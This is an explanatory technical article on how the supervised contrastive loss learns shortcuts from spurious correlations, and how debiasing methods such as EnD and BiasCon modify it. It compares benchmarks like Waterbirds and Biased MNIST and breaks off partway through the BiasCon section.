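# Debiasing with the supervised contrastive loss

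## What are shortcuts and bias-conflicting samples, and how is debiasing measured?

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs, into classes. If an irrelevant property of the examples correlates with the label, the classifier may rely on that property and fail on inputs where the correlation doesn't hold. Debiasing methods try to prevent this. Some of them modify the supervised contrastive loss, a training objective that pulls a neural network's representations of samples from the same class together and pushes those of other samples apart.

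*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of animal photographs in which 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. A network trained on these photographs can classify most of them correctly using only the ground, but it will then mistake a cow on sand for a camel. Rules like this are shortcuts, which *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) defines as "unintended decision rules that are unable to generalize".

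In this example, the ground is the bias attribute, which many papers call the "spurious attribute". It correlates with the label in the training data but has no bearing on what the animal is. A bias label is an annotation that records the ground in a photograph. A cow on grass is a bias-aligned sample because it has the usual background for its class, and a cow on sand is a bias-conflicting sample. Each combination of class and bias attribute forms a group, so the photographs fall into four groups. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction by whether the shortcut classifies a sample correctly (bias-aligned) or incorrectly (bias-conflicting).

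### Why ordinary training takes the shortcut

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given $n$ training samples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, ERM looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss

$$J_{\text{ERM}}(\theta) = \frac{\ell(x_1, y_1; \theta) + \ell(x_2, y_2; \theta) + \dots + \ell(x_n, y_n; \theta)}{n},$$

where $\ell$ is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Every sample has the same weight in this average, so a small group has little influence on it.

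Suppose the training set holds photographs of 500 cows and 500 camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. Then 475 cows are on grass, 475 camels are on sand, and 25 of each animal are on the other background. A classifier that uses only the background gets 950 of the 1,000 photographs right, for an average accuracy of 95%, but it scores 0% on cows on sand and camels on grass. A classifier that ignores the background and recognizes the animal 94% of the time in every group would be far more useful, even though its average accuracy would be lower.

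The loss behaves in much the same way. A model that has learned nothing gives each class a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.693 per sample. If it then learns to predict the class from the background with 95% confidence, the loss falls to 0.051 on each bias-aligned sample and rises to 3.0 on each bias-conflicting one, for an average of 0.199. The average loss has fallen by more than 70% before the network has learned anything about animals. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 50 conflicting photographs, so ERM still pushes the network to classify them correctly, but a large network can do that by memorizing them.

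Results from real networks fit this account. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained an image network with ERM on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. By the end of training, the network classified all the training images correctly, but only 60.0% of the test images in its worst group. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, its test accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to the results of the invented background-only classifier above.

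Scarcity is only part of the explanation, since a correlated attribute does harm only if it is easier to learn than the class. Nam and colleagues showed this with coloured digits, 99% of which had the colour usual for their digit. A network trained to name the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on a test set without the correlation, compared with 96.4% for a network whose training data also lacked it. When they trained a network to name the colour instead, with the digit as the misleading attribute, the correlation reduced accuracy only from 100% to 99.97%. The order of learning also differed. In the harmful case, the loss on bias-aligned samples quickly dropped to near zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting samples rose before falling. Many debiasing methods assume that real datasets behave like this. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) also assume this in *SelecMix*, but note that researchers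 dispute its relevance to real-world data.

A classifier can keep relying on shortcuts even when another feature always predicts the label. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, analysed a linear classifier in which one input always equals the label and many others each match the label only with some probability above one half. With unlimited data and enough training time, the weights on the unreliable inputs shrink to zero relative to the weight on the reliable one, but with finite training time and strongly biased data, the ratio stays above a positive constant. Park and colleagues attributed this to the lack of bias-conflicting samples, whose labels the unreliable inputs do not predict.

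### Three ways to count accuracy

Average accuracy hides the failure, so researchers report other figures beside it. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{wg}} = \min_{g}\ P\big(\text{prediction correct} \mid \text{group } g\big).$$

Unbiased accuracy is the accuracy on a test set in which the bias attribute does not predict the label. Nam and colleagues build such a set by taking the same number of samples for every combination of class and attribute, so unbiased accuracy is the average of the accuracies on these combinations. They also report accuracy on only the bias-conflicting samples in that set.

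A model's average accuracy, its mean accuracy over the groups and its worst-group accuracy can differ widely. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) report the accuracy of an ERM network on each of the four Waterbirds groups: 99.3% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. Its average accuracy is 97.3%, the mean over the groups is 85.4%, and its worst-group accuracy is 72.6%. For their ERM network on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the same three figures are 95.6%, 82.7% and 47.2%.

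Average accuracy also depends on how the groups are weighted. The Waterbirds test set, unlike the training set, has as many images of each type of bird on land as on water, so Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data before averaging.

The unbiased accuracy of a classifier that uses only the shortcut also depends on the number of classes. In the cow and camel example, the background-only classifier gets 50%, which is chance level. With ten classes and ten colours, a classifier that uses only colour gets 10%.

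### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on debiasing comes from a small number of datasets, and in several of them researchers deliberately introduced the correlation between the shortcut and the label.

| Dataset | Class | Bias attribute | Minority in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 5% of each class; 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images |
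| CelebA, hair colour | blond or not | gender | 1,387 blond men among 162,770 images |
| Colored MNIST | digit, 0 to 9 | colour of the digit | 0.5% to 5% of 60,000 images |
| Biased MNIST | digit, 0 to 9 | colour of the background | set by the experimenter |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ten kinds of object | type of image corruption | 0.5% to 5% of 50,000 images |
| BFFHQ | age of a face | gender | usually 0.5% |
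| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of a demographic identity | 0.9% in the group where ERM does worst |
| UrbanCars | urban or country car | background, and an object beside the car | 5% for each attribute, about 0.25% for both at once |

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. CelebA is less artificial, and its bias-conflicting samples are not always rare or hard to classify. Women who are not blond are bias-conflicting by definition, but they far outnumber the blond men, and the ERM network of Liu and colleagues classified 95.1% of them correctly.

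Corrupted CIFAR-10 has two versions. One pairs each kind of object with an effect such as snow, fog or pixelation, and the other mostly uses types of noise and blur. CivilComments is the only text dataset in the table. It covers eight identities, each with one group of toxic comments and one of non-toxic comments. That gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

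UrbanCars contains two shortcuts, the background and the object beside the car. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), each agrees with the class with a probability of 0.95, independently of the other, so only about 20 of the 8,000 training images contradict both. Li and colleagues built the dataset to expose a problem with debiasing methods, which is that removing one shortcut can make the network rely more on the other.

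Several research groups have made coloured-digit datasets with similar names, but results on one do not carry over to another. The Colored MNIST of Nam and colleagues has ten digits and ten colours. Biased MNIST, from Bahng and colleagues, colours the background instead of the digit. Zhang and colleagues use a version with five classes, each a pair of digits, and five colours. With 99.5% of the training samples bias-aligned, the debiasing method of Nam and colleagues reached an unbiased accuracy of 63.4% on their own dataset. With the same share on the five-class version, Zhang and colleagues measured 25.0% for that method and 20.1% for ERM on randomly coloured test digits, where guessing from colour alone would give 20%.

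Papers also differ in which percentage of samples they report. Nam and colleagues give the percentage that are bias-aligned, from 95% to 99.5%. Hwang and colleagues cover the same range of difficulty but give the percentage that are bias-conflicting, from 0.5% to 5%. A "ratio" of 99.5 in one table can therefore describe the same setting as a "ratio" of 0.5 in another, and a higher number means a harder task in the first table but an easier one in the second.

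### The standard comparison methods

New debiasing methods usually appear in a table beside ERM and a few older rivals. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$J_{\text{DRO}}(\theta) = \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training samples in group $g$. It needs a group label for every training sample. It also needs strong regularization, meaning some restraint that keeps the network from fitting its training data perfectly; without it, every group's training loss goes to zero and the maximum has nothing left to act on.

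Learning from Failure, from Nam and colleagues, uses no group labels in training. It trains two networks at the same time, pushing the first to rely on whatever is easy to learn and giving more weight in the second to samples the first does badly on. Just Train Twice, from Liu and colleagues, is simpler. It trains an ERM network briefly, collects the training samples that this network misclassifies, and trains a new network on data in which those samples are repeated many times.

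Liu and colleagues compared the four methods by worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 72.6% | 47.2% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 78.0% | 77.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 69.9% |

Methods without group labels can score higher than Group DRO, though researchers often treat it as their ceiling. On Colored MNIST with 99.5% bias-aligned samples, Nam and colleagues measured an unbiased accuracy of 59.7% for Group DRO and 63.4% for their own method. Unbiased accuracy averages over all groups, so it doesn't quite measure what Group DRO optimizes, which is performance on the worst group.

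The ERM baseline also varies. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% for ERM, Zhang and colleagues report 62.6%, and Sagawa and colleagues report between 6.7% and 60.0%, depending on regularization and when training stops. An improvement over ERM therefore means little unless the same people tuned both methods with equal care.

Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice train without group labels, but Liu and colleagues used such labels to tune them, choosing settings by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 78.0% to 44.1% for Learning from Failure and from 86.7% to 62.5% for Just Train Twice. The validation set can be small, since Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with 119 labelled images, though it dropped to 76.0% with half as many. Tuning this way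 still requires someone to know what the bias attribute is and label it for at least some images.

### Where the shortcut sits inside the network

Group DRO, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice all change how much each sample counts in the loss. Contrastive methods instead act on each sample's representation, which is the vector that the encoder outputs for it. The encoder is the network up to its last hidden layer. A final layer turns the representation into class scores.

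Contrastive methods usually divide each representation by its length, $z = f_{\text{enc}}(x)/\lVert f_{\text{enc}}(x)\rVert$, which places every sample on a sphere of radius 1. The similarity of two samples is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which equals the dot product $z^\top z'$ because both vectors have length 1. It ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at a right angle, to −1 for opposite ones. Since $\lVert z - z'\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,z^\top z'$, raising the similarity of two samples brings them closer together.

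A bias attribute measurably affects these similarities. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) applied the encoder of CLIP, a large model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions, unchanged to UrbanCars. Pairs of cars of the same class on the same type of background had a mean cosine similarity of 0.630, compared with 0.589 for pairs that differed only in background and 0.584 for pairs that differed only in class. Changing the background therefore lowered the similarity almost as much as changing the class. A linear classifier trained on the same representations classified 81.2% of the test images correctly overall, but only 38.7% in the worst of the groups that contradict both shortcuts, so large-scale pretraining had not eliminated the problem.

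## What does the supervised contrastive loss do, and why does it still learn shortcuts?

The supervised contrastive loss, or SupCon, trains an encoder by comparing samples with one another. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak et al., 2020) introduced it as an alternative to cross-entropy. It grew out of self-supervised contrastive learning, in which a network learns, without labels, to give two altered copies of an image similar representations and to keep them apart from those of all other images. SupCon uses labels to give all images of a class similar representations and to keep them apart from those of other classes.

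### The loss

In each training batch, random cropping, recolouring and similar changes turn every image into two altered copies, called views. The encoder computes a representation of each view, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps this to a lower-dimensional vector $z$ of length 1. The loss acts on these vectors. After training, Khosla and colleagues discard the projection head, freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its representations with cross-entropy.

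Take one view $i$ as the anchor. Let $A(i)$ be all the other views in the batch, $P(i)$ the positives, which are the views in $A(i)$ with the anchor's label, and $N(i)$ the negatives, which are the rest. The loss for this anchor is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(z_i^\top z_a/\tau)},$$

where $|P(i)|$ is the number of positives and $\tau$ is the temperature, which Khosla and colleagues set to 0.1. The fraction is the positive's softmax share, $\pi_{ip}$. Every view $a$ in $A(i)$ has such a share, $\pi_{ia}$. The shares add up to 1, and each grows exponentially with the view's similarity to the anchor. The total loss is the sum of $L_i$ over all anchors.

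Khosla and colleagues also tried averaging over the positives inside the logarithm:

$$L_i^{\text{in}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{p \in P(i)} \pi_{ip}}{|P(i)|}.$$

The two versions of the loss differ only in the order of two steps. The outside version, which is what "SupCon" normally means, takes the logarithm for each positive and then averages, while the inside version averages first. A single positive with a tiny share makes the outside loss large, whereas in the inside version a few close positives can make up for any number of distant ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the outside version reached an accuracy of 78.7% and the inside version 67.4%.

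Despite its name, *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (Chuang, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) addresses a different problem. It corrects for false negatives, which are samples from the anchor's class that training without labels wrongly pushes away from the anchor.

### How strongly each sample pulls

The gradient of the loss shows how much each sample counts. The denominator is the same for every positive, so the loss splits into two parts:

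$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \frac{z_i^\top z_p}{\tau} + \log \sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(z_i^\top z_a/\tau).$$

Differentiating the first part with respect to $z_i$ gives minus the mean of the positives, divided by $\tau$. The second part gives the average of all views, weighted by their shares, again divided by $\tau$. Training moves against the gradient, so the anchor moves in the direction

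$$-\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left[\sum_{p \in P(i)} \left(\frac{1}{|P(i)|} - \pi_{ip}\right) z_p \;-\; \sum_{n \in N(i)} \pi_{in}\, z_n\right].$$

A positive pulls the anchor with a weight of $1/|P(i)|$ minus its softmax share, and a negative pushes the anchor away with a weight equal to its share. If a positive's share exceeds $1/|P(i)|$, its weight drops below zero and it pushes the anchor away too. Because the shares add up to 1, the net pull of the positives equals the total push of the negatives. Differentiating with respect to $z_p$ gives the same weight, so the anchor and the positive pull each other equally hard.

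The inside version has the same gradient, except that it replaces $1/|P(i)|$ with the positive's softmax weight among the positives alone. As a result, it barely pulls distant positives toward the anchor.

### A worked example

Suppose the anchor is a cow on grass, and the encoder has learned mostly to recognize backgrounds. The batch contains 100 positives, of which 99 are cows on grass with a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor and one is a cow on sand with a similarity of 0.1. It also contains 100 camels on sand with a similarity of 0 and one camel on grass with a similarity of 0.8. At a temperature of 0.1, the exponentials for these four groups are $e^9 \approx 8103$, $e^1 \approx 2.7$, $e^0 = 1$ and $e^8 \approx 2981$ per image. Summed over the batch, they give a denominator of about 805,289.

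| Samples | Number | Similarity | Share of each | Effect of each on the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 99 | 0.9 | 0.01006 | push of 0.00006 |
| Cow on sand | 1 | 0.1 | 0.000003 | pull of 0.009997 |
| Camels on sand | 100 | 0 | 0.000001 | push of 0.000001 |
| Camel on grass | 1 | 0.8 | 0.0037 | push of 0.0037 |

The cow on sand has the largest weight of any sample, so SupCon works against the shortcut at this stage. But its weight can't exceed 1/100, however far away it is, because a share can't fall below zero. Even if all 100 bias-aligned cows pull on it, the weights add up to at most 1. Cross-entropy has a similar limit, since the gradient on a misclassified sample's score for the correct class is at most 1. SupCon therefore gives a rare sample no special treatment. The inside version would be much worse, because its weight on the cow on sand would be only about 0.00000001.

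The situation is less favourable at the start of training, when all similarities are about equal. Each of the 201 other samples then has a share of 1/201, each positive pulls with a weight of 0.005, and the 99 cows on grass supply 99% of the pull. In a representation with one coordinate for the animal (1 for a cow, −1 for a camel) and another for the background (1 for grass, −1 for sand), the mean of the positives is 1 on the animal coordinate and 0.98 on the background coordinate. The background gets almost as strong a signal as the animal, so the network will learn the background first if it is even slightly easier to recognize.

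Once the network has learned the background, most anchors do little to push it to separate the classes by anything else. For each cow on grass, 99 of the 100 positives are already close and 100 of the 101 negatives are already far away. Among the cows, the shortcut fails badly only when the anchor is the one on sand, because every positive is far away and 100 of the 101 negatives are close.

### The optimum has no shortcut, but training may not get there

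If training reached the lowest possible loss, the shortcut would vanish from the representations of the training data, because the cow on sand would be at the same point as every other cow. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* that SupCon is at its minimum exactly when each class collapses to a single point and these points form a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far from one another. Two classes sit at opposite poles of the sphere, and three form an equilateral triangle. The proof assumes classes of equal size, an encoder that can place every sample anywhere, and enough dimensions for the simplex to fit.

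The theorem doesn't cover how training reaches the optimum. Graf and colleagues showed that cross-entropy has the same optimum if the lengths of the representations are limited and the classifier's weights are regularized, yet cross-entropy still learns shortcuts. They also found that SupCon is slow to fit samples that contradict the general pattern. They randomized some of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and counted the training steps until the network classified every training image correctly. With cross-entropy, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of wrong labels. With SupCon, it grew faster, and when more than 80% of the labels were corrupted, the network never fitted the data. They attribute this to the number of same-class pairs, which grows with the square of the class size.

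Resistance to wrong labels is usually an advantage, but it may also delay learning from bias-conflicting samples, because a network that has learned only backgrounds can't distinguish a cow on sand from a mislabelled camel. That experiment didn't test this, since its wrong labels were random.

Collapse on the training data also doesn't guarantee collapse on new images. A network can memorize that one cow on sand belongs with the cows and still misplace a new image of a cow on sand. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, using a linear model and a simplified supervised contrastive loss. Every solution with minimal loss collapses the classes on the training data, but some of these solutions still separate subclasses, such as fluffy and non-fluffy dogs, on new data. The solution with the smallest weights collapses the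 subclasses on new data too.

Xue and colleagues also trained a neural network with SupCon on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to 20 broader ones. They gave the network only the 20 broad labels. For about 200 passes through the data, its representations became better at distinguishing the 100 narrow classes, and then they became worse. SupCon can thus learn an attribute and later discard it. Longer training wouldn't necessarily remove a bias attribute, though, because the theory behind the result assumes that all combinations of class and attribute are equally common. Under that assumption, the network can discard the attribute without getting worse at telling the classes apart, whereas a bias attribute helps to tell them apart on nearly every training sample.

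Researchers outside debiasing often see class collapse as a fault. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025), for instance, offers guidelines for keeping some variance within each class. Debiasing should remove the variance that comes from the bias attribute, but it can leave other differences between members of a class.

### A hidden condition and a definition of bias

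Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning*, explain SupCon's weakness in terms of margins. They start from the requirement that every positive $i$ be more similar to the anchor than every negative $j$ by at least a margin $\epsilon$:

$$s_j^- - s_i^+ \le -\epsilon \quad \text{for all } i, j,$$

where $s$ is the similarity to the anchor. To turn this into a loss, they penalize the largest violation for each positive, and replace the maximum with a smooth approximation, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials:

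$$\max\big(-\epsilon, \{s_j^- - s_i^+\}_j\big) \approx \log\Big(e^{-\epsilon} + \sum_j e^{s_j^- - s_i^+}\Big) = -\log \frac{e^{s_i^+}}{e^{s_i^+ - \epsilon} + \sum_j e^{s_j^-}}.$$

Summing this over all positives gives a loss that Barbano and colleagues call ε-SupInfoNCE. Each denominator in it contains the negatives and one positive, while SupCon's contains the negatives and all the positives. To derive SupCon in the same way, they need a further condition, $s_t^+ - s_i^+ \le 0$ for every two positives $t$ and $i$. Since this must also be true with $t$ and $i$ swapped, it can hold only if all positives are equally similar to the anchor.

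This hidden condition requires the cow on sand to be as close to the anchor as the cows on grass. In theory, that is what debiasing needs, but Barbano and colleagues argue that the condition does harm in practice. They say that bias-aligned samples are easy to bring together, so training concentrates on them and neglects the bias-conflicting ones. They recorded similarities to the anchor while training with SupCon and ε-SupInfoNCE on Biased MNIST, a dataset of digits on coloured backgrounds, with 99.9% of the training images bias-aligned. Positives with the anchor's colour had similarities close to 1 under both losses, though they were more tightly bunched under SupCon. Positives with a different colour mostly stayed near 0 under SupCon but spread to higher values under ε-SupInfoNCE.

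These measurements show that SupCon leaves same-class pairs with different biases far apart. They don't show that the hidden condition is the cause, and the worked example suggests it isn't. In that example, SupCon slightly pushes the cows on grass away, while ε-SupInfoNCE, with no margin and the same averaging, would pull each of them with a weight of 0.0028. Both losses would pull the cow on sand about equally hard, with a weight of 0.00999 for ε-SupInfoNCE. SupCon therefore puts relatively more of its force on the conflicting sample at that stage of training, so any advantage of ε-SupInfoNCE must arise in some other way.

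Animesh and Chandraker (2023), in *Tuned Contrastive Learning*, also object to the positives in SupCon's denominator, because they reduce the pull of a distant positive from $1/|P(i)|$ to $1/|P(i)| - \pi_{ip}$. Their method enlarges the denominator to make this reduction smaller, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.1% to 79.8%. A strongly bias-conflicting sample has very little to gain from this, since the cow on sand, for example, loses only 0.000003 of its possible pull of 0.01.

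The margin analysis also leads to a definition of bias. Barbano and colleagues call samples "bias-aligned" if they share the anchor's bias attribute, whatever their class, so their definition concerns same-bias and different-bias pairs. Let $d$ be the distance from the anchor, with $+$ for the same class, $-$ for another class, $b$ for the same bias attribute and $b'$ for a different one. A representation is biased if its distances follow the order

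$$d^{+,b} < d^{+,b'} \le d^{-,b} - \epsilon < d^{-,b'} - \epsilon.$$

This is the worst case, in which the order holds for all samples. With a weaker bias, it may hold only for some. The average similarities that Mertia and colleagues measured on UrbanCars follow the same order for the three kinds of pair they compared.

A representation can have this order and still meet the margin requirement. Every cow may be closer to the anchor than any camel, which keeps the training loss low, while cows on grass are still closer than cows on sand. A low contrastive loss therefore does not prove that the bias is gone. The definition also suggests a remedy, making the distances of same-bias and different-bias positives similar. Barbano and colleagues built a debiasing term, FairKL, on this idea.

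### Results without a debiasing term

Barbano and colleagues tested both contrastive losses on Biased MNIST without any debiasing term. The test images have random background colours, so a model that used only colour would get 10% accuracy.

| Loss | 99.9% bias-aligned | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.8% | 62.5% | 79.5% | 90.8% |
| SupCon with a margin | 24.4% | 74.4% | 84.1% | 91.1% |
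| ε-SupInfoNCE | 33.2% | 73.9% | 83.7% | 91.2% |

The contrastive losses did better than cross-entropy, but at 99.9% they still misclassified most of the digits. ε-SupInfoNCE clearly beat SupCon only at that level, where repeated runs of each loss varied by more than three points. The comparison with cross-entropy is also not entirely fair, since Barbano and colleagues took those figures from an earlier paper instead of running the baseline themselves.

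On BFFHQ, the face dataset, the advantage disappeared. Their network reached 54.8% without the debiasing term, compared with a published figure of 56.9% for ordinary training. Some debiasing methods deliberately use SupCon to train a model that captures the bias.

Batch size adds to the difficulty on Biased MNIST. Barbano and colleagues used batches of 256 images. If each image has a 0.1% chance of being bias-conflicting, about 77% of such batches contain no bias-conflicting images. In those batches, colour separates the digits perfectly, so the network doesn't need to use shape to tell them apart. SupCon compares samples only within a batch, so a bias-conflicting image affects the loss only in the few batches that contain it.

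### Why networks learn simple features first

How much easier must a shortcut be before it wins? *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a linear model and gradient descent, without a contrastive loss. Each input consists of a class feature with strength $\beta_c$ and a shortcut feature with strength $\beta_s$, and the shortcut agrees with the label with probability $\alpha$. The model favours the shortcut when

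$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c.$$

If 99% of the samples are bias-aligned, $2\alpha - 1$ is 0.98, which is also the background coordinate in the worked example. The loss then favors the shortcut over the class feature if the shortcut is more than about 2% stronger. At 95% the shortcut must be about 11% stronger, and at 60% it must be five times as strong. Experiments on synthetic data matched the condition, but in real images the strength of each feature isn't known.

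*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) explains the preference for simple features in terms of data compression. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule plus the information needed to correct its mistakes. A complicated rule such as "recognize the animal" takes longer to describe than "look at the ground", so it shortens the total description only if it avoids enough mistakes. Avoiding mistakes on 25 cows with the wrong background may not be enough. In a larger dataset with the same proportions, the shortcut makes more mistakes, and the complicated rule eventually gives the shorter total. Neural networks learned features in the predicted order on a partly synthetic benchmark. More data doesn't always help, because it can also favor learning cues that are complex but unreliable.

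In contrastive learning, an easy feature can suppress a harder one entirely. Xue and colleagues proved this for contrastive learning without labels. If the representation has too few dimensions for all the features, the solution with the smallest weights keeps only the features that vary most between samples. If the class feature isn't among them, its weight is zero, even though another solution with the same loss would keep it. To test this, they added random, irrelevant bits to the CIFAR-10 images. A narrow network reached 86.7% accuracy, and one 32 times as wide reached 97.7%.

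If the random changes that produce the two views disturb the class feature but leave the irrelevant one intact, the network can match the views by the irrelevant feature alone. Xue and colleagues proved that the class feature can then disappear, no matter how many dimensions the representation has.

These suppression theorems don't cover SupCon. Labels offer some protection, because a feature that varies independently of the class can't bring same-class samples together. On CIFAR-100 with a random bit added, the supervised loss reached a class accuracy of 61.1%, compared with 52.3% for the loss without labels and 63.9% for the two combined. This protection doesn't extend to shortcuts, because they correlate with the class.

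### Adding a loss on views of the same image

Deng and Yang (2025) combine a supervised and a self-supervised part in *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss*. They argue that SupCon creates shortcuts by treating all images of a class as positives, since the network can rely on superficial patterns that many of these images share, such as texture or background. Their loss, ConTeX, is a weighted sum $\lambda L_a + (1-\lambda) L_b$ of two parts. For an anchor $i$ whose other view is $j$, these are

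$$L_a = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{n \in N(i)} \exp(z_i^\top z_n/\tau)},$$

$$L_b = -\log\left(1 + \frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i),\, a \ne j} \exp(z_i^\top z_a/\tau)}\right).$$

The first part is SupCon without the positives in the denominator. Every positive therefore pulls with the full weight of $1/|P(i)|$, however close it already is. In the worked example, this would give the cows on grass 99% of the pull again, so this part doesn't discourage the shortcut. The second part draws the two views of an image together and pushes all other images away, including those of the same class. It pushes the most similar images hardest, which breaks up the cluster of cows on grass. But two views of the same cow normally share a background, so this part discourages the shortcut only if the random changes alter the background.

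On Biased MNIST, the training procedure may matter more than the loss. Deng and Yang randomly change the colours of 80% of the training images and turn 20% grey. With this procedure and bias labels, ConTeX reached 95.0% accuracy when 99.9% of the training images were bias-aligned, and 90.4% at 99.97%. Deng and Yang measured 92.8% and 67.5% for BiasCon, an earlier contrastive loss that also uses bias labels. When Barbano and colleagues ran BiasCon without colour changes and without showing the network extra bias-conflicting images, it reached only 15.1% at 99.9%. The gap between the two BiasCon results is far larger than the gap between BiasCon and ConTeX.

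The ConTeX abstract reports a 22.9% improvement over "original contrastive loss functions" on Biased MNIST. That figure equals ConTeX's lead over BiasCon at 99.97%, and the paper gives no result for plain SupCon on this dataset. Without bias labels, ConTeX reached 74.0% at 99.9%, compared with 65.6% for the best rival. Deng and Yang also report that two views of the same image are often less similar in SupCon's networks than in ConTeX's. This is weak evidence of a shortcut in SupCon, since ConTeX directly trains the network to make such views similar.

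A more direct change is to stop giving every positive the same weight, $1/|P(i)|$. *SpurCon* (2026), a paper on medical images, divides the positives into sets and weights each set separately, so that same-class samples with different bias attributes can count for more. This requires knowing or guessing each sample's bias attribute.

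## How is the loss changed when the bias of each sample is labelled?

If every training sample has a bias label, the loss can treat a cow on sand differently from a cow on grass. The label doesn't have to name the visual property that the network might exploit. In *EnD*, Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto (2021) trained a network on 898 chest X-rays from two Italian hospitals to detect COVID-19. Most scans from one hospital were of infected patients, and most from the other were of uninfected patients. They used the hospital as the bias label, so they didn't have to work out how the two sets of scans differed.

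### EnD: pulling some pairs together and others apart

EnD, which stands for "entangling and disentangling", adds two terms to the cross-entropy. Both use the cosine similarities $z_i^\top z_j$ between the samples in a batch. Let $J(i)$ be the samples that have the same class as sample $i$ but a different bias attribute. The entangling term is

$$R_{\text{ent}} = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} \frac{1}{|J(i)|}\sum_{j \in J(i)} z_i^\top z_j,$$

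where $M$ is the number of samples in the batch. It reaches zero when every sample points in the same direction as its different-bias classmates. The disentangling term is

$$R_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b} \frac{1}{M_b^2}\sum_{i,j:\; b_i = b_j = b} \big|z_i^\top z_j\big|,$$

where $B$ is the number of values the bias attribute can take and $M_b$ is the number of samples with the value $b$. Because of the absolute value, this term drives same-bias samples toward right angles and not toward opposite directions.

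The disentangling term ignores the class, so it can penalize a perfect representation almost as much as a biased one. Suppose a batch has 99 cows and one camel on grass. If the network has learned the animals perfectly and places cows and camels at right angles, the part of the term for grass is $(99^2 + 1^2)/100^2 \approx 0.98$. If the network has learned only the background, it is 1. The values are close because nearly every animal on grass is a cow. The entangling term differs much more between the two cases. It is 0 for the perfect representation and 1 for a network that has learned only the background and places grass and sand at right angles.

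Experiments support this. On Biased MNIST with 99.7% of the training images bias-aligned, Tartaglione and colleagues report accuracies of 33.4% for ordinary training, 45.7% with only the disentangling term, 75.4% with only the entangling term and 83.7% with both. But the entangling term needs at least one sample of the same class with a different bias attribute, so it has no effect on a class whose samples all share one bias attribute, while the disentangling term still works for such a class.

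A network trained with EnD still learns the shortcut at first. In a run where 99.5% of the images were bias-aligned, the network learned the colours within a few passes through the data. Once the cross-entropy was small, the two added terms dominated the loss, and accuracy on randomly coloured images rose quickly. On the X-rays, EnD raised balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on infected and uninfected patients, from 64.6% to 72.2% for one hospital and from 69.9% to 75.9% for the other.

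### BiasCon: only different-bias classmates are positives

Hong and Yang (2021), in *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning*, built the same idea into SupCon. Their Bias-Contrastive loss, or BiasCon, uses $J(i)$ as the set of positives:

$$L_i^{\text{BiasCon}} = -\frac{1}{|J(i)|}\sum_{j \in J(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(z_i^\top z_a/\tau)}.$$

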